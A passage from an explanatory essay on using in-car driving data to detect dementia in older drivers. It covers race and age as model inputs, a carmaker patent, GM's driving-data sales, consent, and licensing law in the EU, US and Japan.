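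Race may have ranked so high for reasons that would not help the model with new drivers. It could have helped the model recognise drivers whose other months were in the training data. It could also have been partly a proxy for location, including Baltimore's roads or the way its clinics record diagnoses, because 150 of the 218 Black drivers lived around Baltimore and only two around Cooperstown.

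There is a reasonable case for including race in a model. If unimpaired Black drivers do cut back on driving faster, a model that includes race could account for this and give fewer false alarms. Leaving race out also does not keep that information out of the model, because a driver's home area and destinations can reveal much of it.

The case against adjusting scores for race is stronger at present. With so few impaired Black drivers in the data, any adjustment would be based on a handful of people, and uneven diagnosis could skew it in the wrong direction. Two people who drive identically would also get different scores because of their race. Including the likely causes of differences in driving between groups would be better, such as the distance to shops and the density of main roads, which researchers can work out from a home address. Researchers should still record race so that they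 can compare error rates.

### Age as an input

The argument for including age is that the risk of impairment rises steeply with it. Suppose a driving pattern is four times as common among impaired drivers as among unimpaired ones. The odds of impairment after seeing the pattern are then

$$\text{new odds} = 4 \times \text{old odds}$$

The pattern raises the estimated risk from a prior of 5% to 17% for a 67-year-old, and from a prior of 30% to 63% for an 85-year-old. A doctor who ignored age would overestimate the younger driver's risk or underestimate the older driver's.

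The argument against using age in the estimate is that it can outweigh the driving data. If the cut-off is a 50% probability of impairment, the 85-year-old is flagged and the 67-year-old is not, although they drive in the same way. The 67-year-old would be flagged only for a driving pattern at least 19 times as common among impaired drivers as among unimpaired drivers, while 2.3 times would be enough for the 85-year-old. The older driver might reasonably question the value of recording their driving.

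Using age is easier to justify in a medical score than in a licensing decision. A doctor wants the best estimate of whether a patient is impaired and already knows the patient's age. A licensing authority needs to know whether a particular person drives safely, and a high risk of dementia based on age is weak evidence about that. Whether discrimination law allows the use of age is a separate question. In either setting, a report should show the evidence from driving separately from the risk based on age, so that readers can see how much each contributes.

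### Individual data compared with age-based rules

Some places, including Japan, require extra tests once drivers reach a certain age. Supporters of driving data could argue that judging people by how they drive is fairer. This is true only if age is a poor guide to individual ability and a driving score is a better one. The score must also not act as a proxy for age, its errors must be easier to justify than those of an age rule, and nearly everyone must be able to provide the data.

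Age is informative about groups of drivers but a poor guide to individuals. The Star's *When is it time to stop driving?* (2026) reports advocates' view that age alone does not measure driving ability. In the Swiss study, the odds of failing a supervised driving test rose 9% with each year of age, which multiplies them by 2.4 over a decade. If 10% of 70-year-olds failed, about 21% of 80-year-olds would, so most 80-year-olds would still pass.

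Crash statistics are also not a simple reason to single out older drivers. *Older Driver Safety Research*, from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, describes a study in which drivers aged 65 and over had a 27% lower crash rate than those aged 35 to 54, but a 40% higher fatal crash rate. Frailty probably explains part of the higher fatal crash rate, since Li and colleagues note that osteoporosis and other illnesses make older people more likely to die in a crash.

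It is much less clear that a driving score is a better guide than age. In the Nebraska study, driving data alone classified drivers not used to build the model less accurately than age, sex and education did. In the *Neurology* study of DRIVES participants, driving measures alone did better than demographics, APOE ε4 and cognitive scores combined, but the team had no outside sample to test this on. Those models predict a diagnosis rather than safe driving. A score built from road-test results might do better, but nobody has yet shown this.

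A score can also depend on age through proxies. In the Massachusetts survey, older people drove less often and covered fewer miles. Retirement reduces rush-hour driving, and poorer night vision keeps some older people from driving after dark. A model that uses mileage, rush-hour trips and night trips could therefore estimate age fairly well without being given a date of birth.

Removing every trace of age would not work either. Suppose a score had to flag the same share of people in two age groups, with the same sensitivity $s$ and false positive rate $f$ in both. The share it flags in a group with prevalence $p$ is $ps + (1-p)f$, so equal shares require

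$$(p_1 - p_2)(s - f) = 0$$

Prevalence differs between the groups, so $s$ must equal $f$. The score would then flag unimpaired people at the same rate as impaired ones, which makes it useless. *The Pokémon Theorem* proves a more general version of this result.

A more reasonable check is to compare false positive rates among unimpaired people of different ages. Even a well-calibrated score will probably show some gap, because the prevalence of impairment differs by age. But if the score flags healthy 80-year-olds about as often as a model that uses only age, it is effectively an age rule, even though it uses driving data.

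Suppose all 2,000 drivers in groups A and B are over 75. Testing everyone over 75 would include 1,700 unimpaired people, 850 from each group. Using the driving score to choose whom to test would include only 340 unimpaired people, which is a large improvement even for group B. But 255 of those 340 are from group B, and the score would miss 60 impaired drivers whom the age rule would have tested.

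If a flag leads only to a short memory test, some inequality is probably acceptable in order to spare 1,360 healthy people the trip, provided that researchers keep trying to reduce the inequality. If a flag led straight to the loss of a licence, drivers in group B would lose their licences because they live near the shops, and that inequality would be very hard to defend.

Finally, some older drivers cannot provide the data. LongROAD accepted only people who did most of their driving in one car, made in 1996 or later and with an accessible diagnostic port. Someone who borrows a daughter's car twice a week has no such driving record. An authority that replaced its age rule with a driving score would still need a rule for these drivers, and age would be the easiest to apply.

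## Consent, disclosure and the right to challenge a score

Even if a score has equal error rates, a company can treat a driver unfairly by calculating it without asking her, and an authority can do so by acting on it without hearing her side. The fifth premise therefore also depends on who receives the score and what they may do with it.

Suppose software in a 78-year-old woman's car flags her for probable mild cognitive impairment (MCI). She lives in a small town, shares the car with her husband and has never had a crash. Six parties might want the result.

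| Recipient | Possible use | Law or duty | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Book a memory assessment, or plan for when she stops driving | In Britain, she must declare relevant medical conditions, but a flag is not a diagnosis | Patented, with no car model announced |
| Family | Ride with her, or press her to stop | Usually no right to her data without her permission | Apps for sharing location exist; sharing a cognitive score is a possibility |
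| Doctor | Check her memory, eyesight and medicines | Confidentiality, with a duty to report dementia in some places | Proposed by researchers |
| Carmaker | Warn her, or sell her data | Privacy law, and probably medical device law if the software offers a diagnosis | Sale of driving data documented; dementia detection patented |
| Insurer | Change her premium | Insurance and credit-reporting law | Pricing by driving data exists; pricing by suspected dementia is only feared |
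| Licensing authority | Order a medical examination or road test | Licensing and administrative law | No clear example |

### The carmakers' patent

In November 2026, news outlets reported that Mazda, Subaru and Suzuki had patented software that classifies drivers as having normal cognition for their age, mild cognitive impairment or dementia. According to AutoSpies' *Automakers Patent System That Detects Dementia By Analyzing Your Driving* (2026), the carmakers share the patent with the drug company Eisai, the sensor supplier Sumitomo Riko, the University of Tsukuba and the Japanese research institute AIST.

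In the main example from Lenta.ru's *Японские машины будут выявлять деменцию у водителей* (2026), a driver who steers smoothly through a bend gets a low score, while one who keeps making small corrections gets a high score. The software compares a new driver with a model built from drivers whose medical status doctors had confirmed.

The developers have not disclosed how accurate the model is, how many drivers they used or which cars will have it. A patent is not evidence of accuracy, because patent offices do not test whether an invention is accurate enough to use on patients. Both outlets rely on a single article on the website CarMoses.

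Steering is worth measuring because an ordinary datalogger hardly records the poor lane control that is common in dementia. A carmaker could also log when the lane-keeping system turns the wheel, which outside researchers usually can't. But crosswinds, worn tyres and arthritis could all increase steering corrections, so the steering measure needs the same checks as hard braking.

The other inputs go well beyond driving. Lenta.ru lists the driver's face, pulse and use of the pedals, along with data from cameras, microphones and radar. The system can also use the driver's phone to measure how fast and evenly they walk, and to count irrelevant answers, requests for repetition and uses of the phrase "I don't know". People with poor hearing may often ask others to repeat themselves, so counting these requests could wrongly flag people with normal cognition.

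The patent probably came out of a longer project. *Automotive and Medical Concert Consortium 2* (Komine, Kitazaki and colleagues, 2021) describes a partnership between AIST, the University of Tsukuba and seven companies to detect dementia early from daily activities such as driving. The abstract does not name the companies, so the patent's connection to the project is an inference. According to Univ Journal, Suzuki has also worked with Hamamatsu University School of Medicine on a cohort study that compares older people's everyday driving with their cognitive test results.

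Some cars already react to a driver's condition, but only in emergencies. Mazda (2024) demonstrated a system that stops the car if the driver seems unconscious and then connects the occupants to an operator. It did not respond the first time the test driver pretended to be unconscious, so he had to try again. News On Japan's *Subaru Unveils Advanced Driver Assistance System* reports that Subaru plans to sell a system by the late 2020s that steers the car to a safe place at the roadside. Unlike an unconscious driver, a driver with suspected MCI can be asked for permission and does not need immediate help.

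Eisai makes the dementia drug Aricept and helped to develop Leqembi (lecanemab), so it could profit if the in-car software leads more people to visit memory clinics. That is a good reason for someone else to measure how many false alarms the software produces, though Eisai's involvement doesn't make the software wrong. Lenta.ru reports that the developers justify early detection partly by saying that people with MCI can return to normal. Some do, but that doesn't show that finding MCI earlier makes recovery more likely.

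### Driving data sold to insurers

The best-documented misuse of driving data involves General Motors. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company and its subsidiary OnStar of collecting and selling precise location and driving data from millions of vehicles without properly telling drivers or getting their consent.

The California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) describes how GM sold driving data to two brokers, Verisk and LexisNexis, from 2020 to 2024, reportedly making about $20 million nationwide. The brokers wanted to build a driver rating that insurers could use to set prices. According to the Attorney General's complaint, GM had recorded speed, rapid acceleration, hard braking and where people drove and parked. Researchers use much the same data to look for mild cognitive impairment.

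Several of the resulting cases are still open:

- **Federal order.** Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC Finalizes GM OnStar Order Over Geolocation Data Practices* dates the final order to 14 January 2026. The FTC banned GM from giving location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must also get express consent before it collects or shares such data, with some exceptions, and let drivers request a copy or deletion.
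- **California.** In May 2026 GM agreed to pay $12.75 million and delete the driving data it still held within 180 days, with limited exceptions. The settlement needed a court's approval.
- **Class action.** In April 2026 a federal judge in Georgia let most claims against GM and the two brokers go ahead, as Bloomberg Law's *GM, Analytics Firms Fail to Shake Lawsuit Over Drivers’ Data* (2026) reports. Law360's *In re: Consumer Vehicle Driving Data Tracking Collection* puts the proposed class at up to 16 million drivers. The ruling means that the claims are legally adequate, and the drivers still have to prove them.
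- **Other states.** In May 2026, Texas and Arkansas were still suing GM, according to White & Case's *California announces landmark US $12.75 million CCPA settlement with General Motors*.

GM closed its Smart Driver programme in 2024, according to the law firm Finnegan. Finnegan also describes smaller Californian penalties over drivers' right to opt out, of $632,500 for Honda and $375,703 for Ford. A filing in the class action, published by the law firm Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy, alleges that Verisk shut its driving-data exchange soon after the litigation began but that LexisNexis kept marketing its own.

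California bars insurers from using driving data to set prices, so drivers there did not pay more because of GM's data sales. The Attorney General says that drivers in other states did pay more. The regulators' announcements concern privacy and insurance prices and do not mention dementia.

An insurer could still charge the flagged woman more without estimating her cognition. If it charges more for hard braking, she pays more whether the cause is poor attention or an awkward junction near her home. Drivers with preclinical Alzheimer's disease also sped less in the DRIVES studies, so driving that raises a clinic's dementia score might earn a discount from an insurer.

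The federal order leaves that kind of pricing in place. In its reply to public comments, the FTC notes that GM drivers may still send data straight to their insurers to get discounts. This is more open than selling the data secretly, but it is less voluntary than it sounds if the woman can't afford the ordinary price.

### Family, doctors and licensing authorities

If the woman shows the flag to her daughter, the daughter can watch her drive, which the software's developers can't do. The New Zealand health service Healthify's *Dementia and driving* advises people with dementia to listen to their friends' and family's concerns. But relatives have their own interests. A daughter who lives far away may want her mother to stop driving at the first sign of trouble, while a husband who no longer drives may want her to keep driving for too long.

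A passenger's presence alone may help older drivers avoid causing a crash. University of Tsukuba's *Cognitively Impaired Older Drivers Are Less Likely to Cause a Crash* describes an analysis of Japanese crashes from 2014 to 2020. According to the university's Japanese summary, *認知機能が低下した高齢運転者は同乗者がいると事故を起こしにくい*, the researchers took drivers aged 75 and over who had been in a collision with another vehicle and compared those mainly at fault with those not at fault. The drivers not at fault were more likely to have had a passenger, whatever their cognitive test result.

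Passengers may point out hazards. They may also refuse to ride with the worst drivers, which would produce the same pattern, although the two groups differed little in age, earlier crashes, time of day and weather. According to the summary, some countries issue licences on condition that the driver takes a passenger. For the flagged woman, that condition would be much milder than a ban.

A doctor can check for cataract, low mood or a new sleeping pill before considering dementia. The doctor's duty to report a patient to the authorities then depends on local law. California generally requires doctors to report patients with Alzheimer's disease, while Japan lets doctors decide whether to report.

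In Japan, dementia is a legal ground for losing a licence, as Peng (2021) notes in *Driving Performance and Its Correlation with Neuropsychological Tests in Senior Drivers*, but mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is not. Under rules in force since March 2017, a driver aged 75 or over whose cognitive test suggests dementia must see a doctor or submit a medical certificate, according to Prefectural University of Kumamoto's *高齢運転者のためのサポートブック*.

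A flag from the car could therefore lead to a medical assessment, a dementia diagnosis and the loss of her licence without anyone watching her drive, even though some people with mild dementia can still pass a road test. A rule like Japan's also gives her a strong reason to hide the flag from her doctor, who may be best able to help.

### The cost of a false alarm

A false alarm may do little harm if it stays private and a prompt assessment clears the driver, since screening did not increase depression or anxiety in IU-CHOICE. The greater danger is that the false alarm leads the driver to stop driving.

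In 2016 Stanford Chihuri and colleagues pooled five studies and found that older people who had stopped driving had 1.91 times the odds of depressive symptoms (95% confidence interval 1.61 to 2.27). But people often stop because they are ill, and illness can also cause depression. The studies adjusted for health to varying degrees, but researchers cannot randomly assign people to stop driving. It is also unclear how well the figure applies to healthy people who stop because of a false alarm. They may find it easier to walk or take the bus than someone who stopped after a stroke, but they may also have more outings to lose.

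The harm depends heavily on where she lives. *高齢者における運転可否判断と運転技能の評価法*, a chapter in a Japanese clinical handbook, calls giving up driving a matter of life and death where public transport is scarce, and urges better transport for people who have stopped driving. Bleisch (2026), in *Neues Fahrtraining soll Senioren in Japan länger das Autofahren ermöglichen*, makes the same point about rural Japan and describes new training that should help older people keep driving safely.

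*The Old and The Furious* (Stevens, 2026) summarises an American article on the same problem, which features an 82-year-old whose largely self-driving Tesla helps him stay independent. Such cars could make giving up driving much less of a hardship. They would also make driving records useless for detecting decline, because the software would do most of the steering and braking.

University of Tsukuba's *Cognitive Screening for Older Drivers Improves Motor Safety* reports that compulsory cognitive tests at licence renewal were associated with fewer car crashes among Japanese people aged 75 and over, but more injuries among cyclists and pedestrians of that age. Presumably some of them had switched from driving to cycling or walking. A study that counts only car crashes would overstate the tests' safety benefit.

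### The cost of a miss

If the software fails to flag an impaired driver, her diagnosis may be delayed or she may crash. Honda's road safety magazine describes an analysis of 1,438,361 Japanese drivers aged 75 and over who took the cognitive test in 2014. Over the next three years, 26,621 of them, or 1.85%, were mainly responsible for a crash that injured someone.

Suppose that impairment doubles this risk to 3.7%. Then about 96 of every 100 missed drivers would cause no such crash in three years. Now suppose an authority takes the licences of 100 flagged drivers, 46 of whom are impaired, as the LongROAD model's figures would imply at a prevalence of 15%. The number who would otherwise have caused an injury crash is

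$$46 \times 3.7\% + 54 \times 1.85\% \approx 2.7$$

so the authority would prevent about three drivers in 100 from injuring someone, and 54 unimpaired people would lose their licences. The doubling is an assumption, and a fatal crash is far worse than a lost licence. But the sum shows why a flag might justify a road test and could hardly justify a ban.

### Consent and failing memory

People with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) can usually understand what a datalogger does and decide whether they want one, so a diagnosis alone does not invalidate their consent. A bigger problem is that consent can go out of date. A driver might agree to the recording at 78 and have forgotten about it by 81. A single tap on a dashboard screen when she bought the car is poor evidence of what she wants three years later.

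A better system would ask the driver for consent again every year and check that she can explain the recording in her own words. While her memory is good, she could also name someone to receive warnings if she can no longer act on them. The recording should stop if she later objects, even if her memory has got worse. Her family and doctor can still ask for an assessment without the recording.

Some drivers would rather not learn that they might have a disease with limited treatment, and a score for preclinical disease could reveal that possibility years before any symptoms. Consent to recording should therefore be separate from consent to hearing the result.

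The usual reply is that a driver's wish not to be told cannot be decisive, because other road users also have a stake. This is a good reason to tell her that she drifts out of her lane, but a much weaker reason to tell her that she probably has mild cognitive impairment, which is a poor guide to crash risk.

### Passengers, shared cars and the incentive to hide

The woman can consent only for herself. If the car uses microphones and cameras, as the patent allows, it may also record her husband and the friends she drives to church, none of whom consented on the dashboard screen. Processing the sound inside the car and deleting it immediately would reduce this problem.

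Because the couple share the car, the software may also have flagged the wrong person. If it attributes his trips to her, she could be questioned about his driving while he is not. Any notice should list the trips behind the score so that she can point out the ones she did not make, but the list would also show each of them where the other had been.

A score can discourage sensible behaviour too. If the woman fears for her licence and knows that giving up night trips can raise her score, she might keep driving at night when she would rather stay at home. A model that counted medical trips, as the Nebraska destination model did, could discourage her from seeing a doctor. The measures would also become less accurate if people changed their driving to lower their scores.

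The evidence on what older drivers would accept is mostly indirect. Few of the people invited to LongROAD joined, and most of those who screened positive in IU-CHOICE refused further assessment, but their reasons may have been unrelated to privacy. Cohort members are a poor guide to what other drivers would accept because they volunteered, and they agreed to research rather than to decisions about their own licences or premiums.

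### The law in the EU, the US and Japan

The law protects the woman very differently depending on where she lives.

| | EU | US | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health data | Strict limits, including on health facts inferred from other data | Federal health privacy law covers doctors and health insurers, but generally not carmakers or car insurers | Collecting someone's medical history needs consent, but official guidelines leave out data that merely suggest it |
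| Automated decisions | A right to human review and to contest the result | No general federal right | No general right in data protection law |
| Age discrimination | Strongest at work; countries may issue shorter licences from 65 | Strongest at work; federally funded programmes also covered, with exceptions for age limits set by law | No general ban; cognitive tests for drivers from 75 |

The first row matters most because the carmaker has inferred that she is ill from how she steers, without anyone telling it. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the stricter rules also apply to data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly, so a dementia score would almost certainly count as health data in the EU, though it might not in Japan. Some American states go further than federal law. Washington State's My Health My Data Act, for example, covers health information that a company infers from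 other data.

EU law on automated decisions also applies to the company that produces the score. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. A carmaker could not easily avoid responsibility by saying that the insurer made the final choice. In 2025 the court added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles used to produce their result.

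Under American credit-reporting law, an insurer that charges a customer more because of a consumer reporting agency's report must tell the customer, who can then see the report and dispute errors. This right may not help much, because a driver can dispute a hard stop that never happened but not how the insurer interprets hard stops. The rule generally doesn't apply if the car sends data straight to the insurer, although state insurance law may still give the driver a right to know the reasons for the higher price.

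A driver has more protection against the state. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Bell v. Burson* (1971) that a state can't take away a driving licence without due process, which normally means notice and a hearing. Later rulings let states suspend a licence before a hearing in some safety cases, if the hearing follows promptly.

Age discrimination law offers limited help to an older driver who wants to challenge a score. In both the EU and the US, a 70-year-old bus driver whose employer dismisses her because of her age has a much stronger claim than a 70-year-old who has to take an extra test to drive to the shops. American disability law may be more useful. A state agency that excludes someone as a danger because of a disability must assess that person individually, and a road test does this far better than a score that mainly reflects age.

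### What a fair procedure needs

No one of these legal systems guarantees the woman everything she needs. A fair procedure would go roughly like this:

1. **Notice.** Before recording starts, she learns what the car measures, who can see it and how to switch it off. The first result goes only to her, or to someone she has chosen.
2. **Reasons.** She gets an explanation in terms of her driving, such as "night trips fell from eight a month to none", and can reply that her club closed or that her husband was at the wheel.
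3. **A medical check.** A doctor looks for treatable causes before anyone draws conclusions about her cognition.
4. **A road test before any restriction.** The examiner should not know her score. If she struggles only in some conditions, the authority can limit her to daylight or local roads instead of banning her.
5. **A decision by a person, with an appeal.** She gets written reasons and can ask for a second test by a different examiner. She keeps driving in the meantime unless a doctor or examiner has found an immediate danger.

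The road test is the most expensive step, so a short memory test could come first. At a prevalence of 15%, the LongROAD model would flag about 297 of every 1,000 drivers, 162 of them unimpaired, if its monthly results held for individual drivers. A memory test with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80%, and errors unrelated to the model's, would leave about 115 impaired and 32 unimpaired drivers for the road test, halving the number of road tests. However, about 20 of the impaired drivers the model flagged would not get a road test, nor would anyone with good memory but poor eyesight.

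To make an appeal worthwhile, a driver would need her own trip records and the model's error rates for people like her. Many drivers would also need help, because the people most likely to be impaired are also the least able to assemble a case. If the carmaker treats the model as a trade secret, the licensing authority should disregard the score and rely on the road test.
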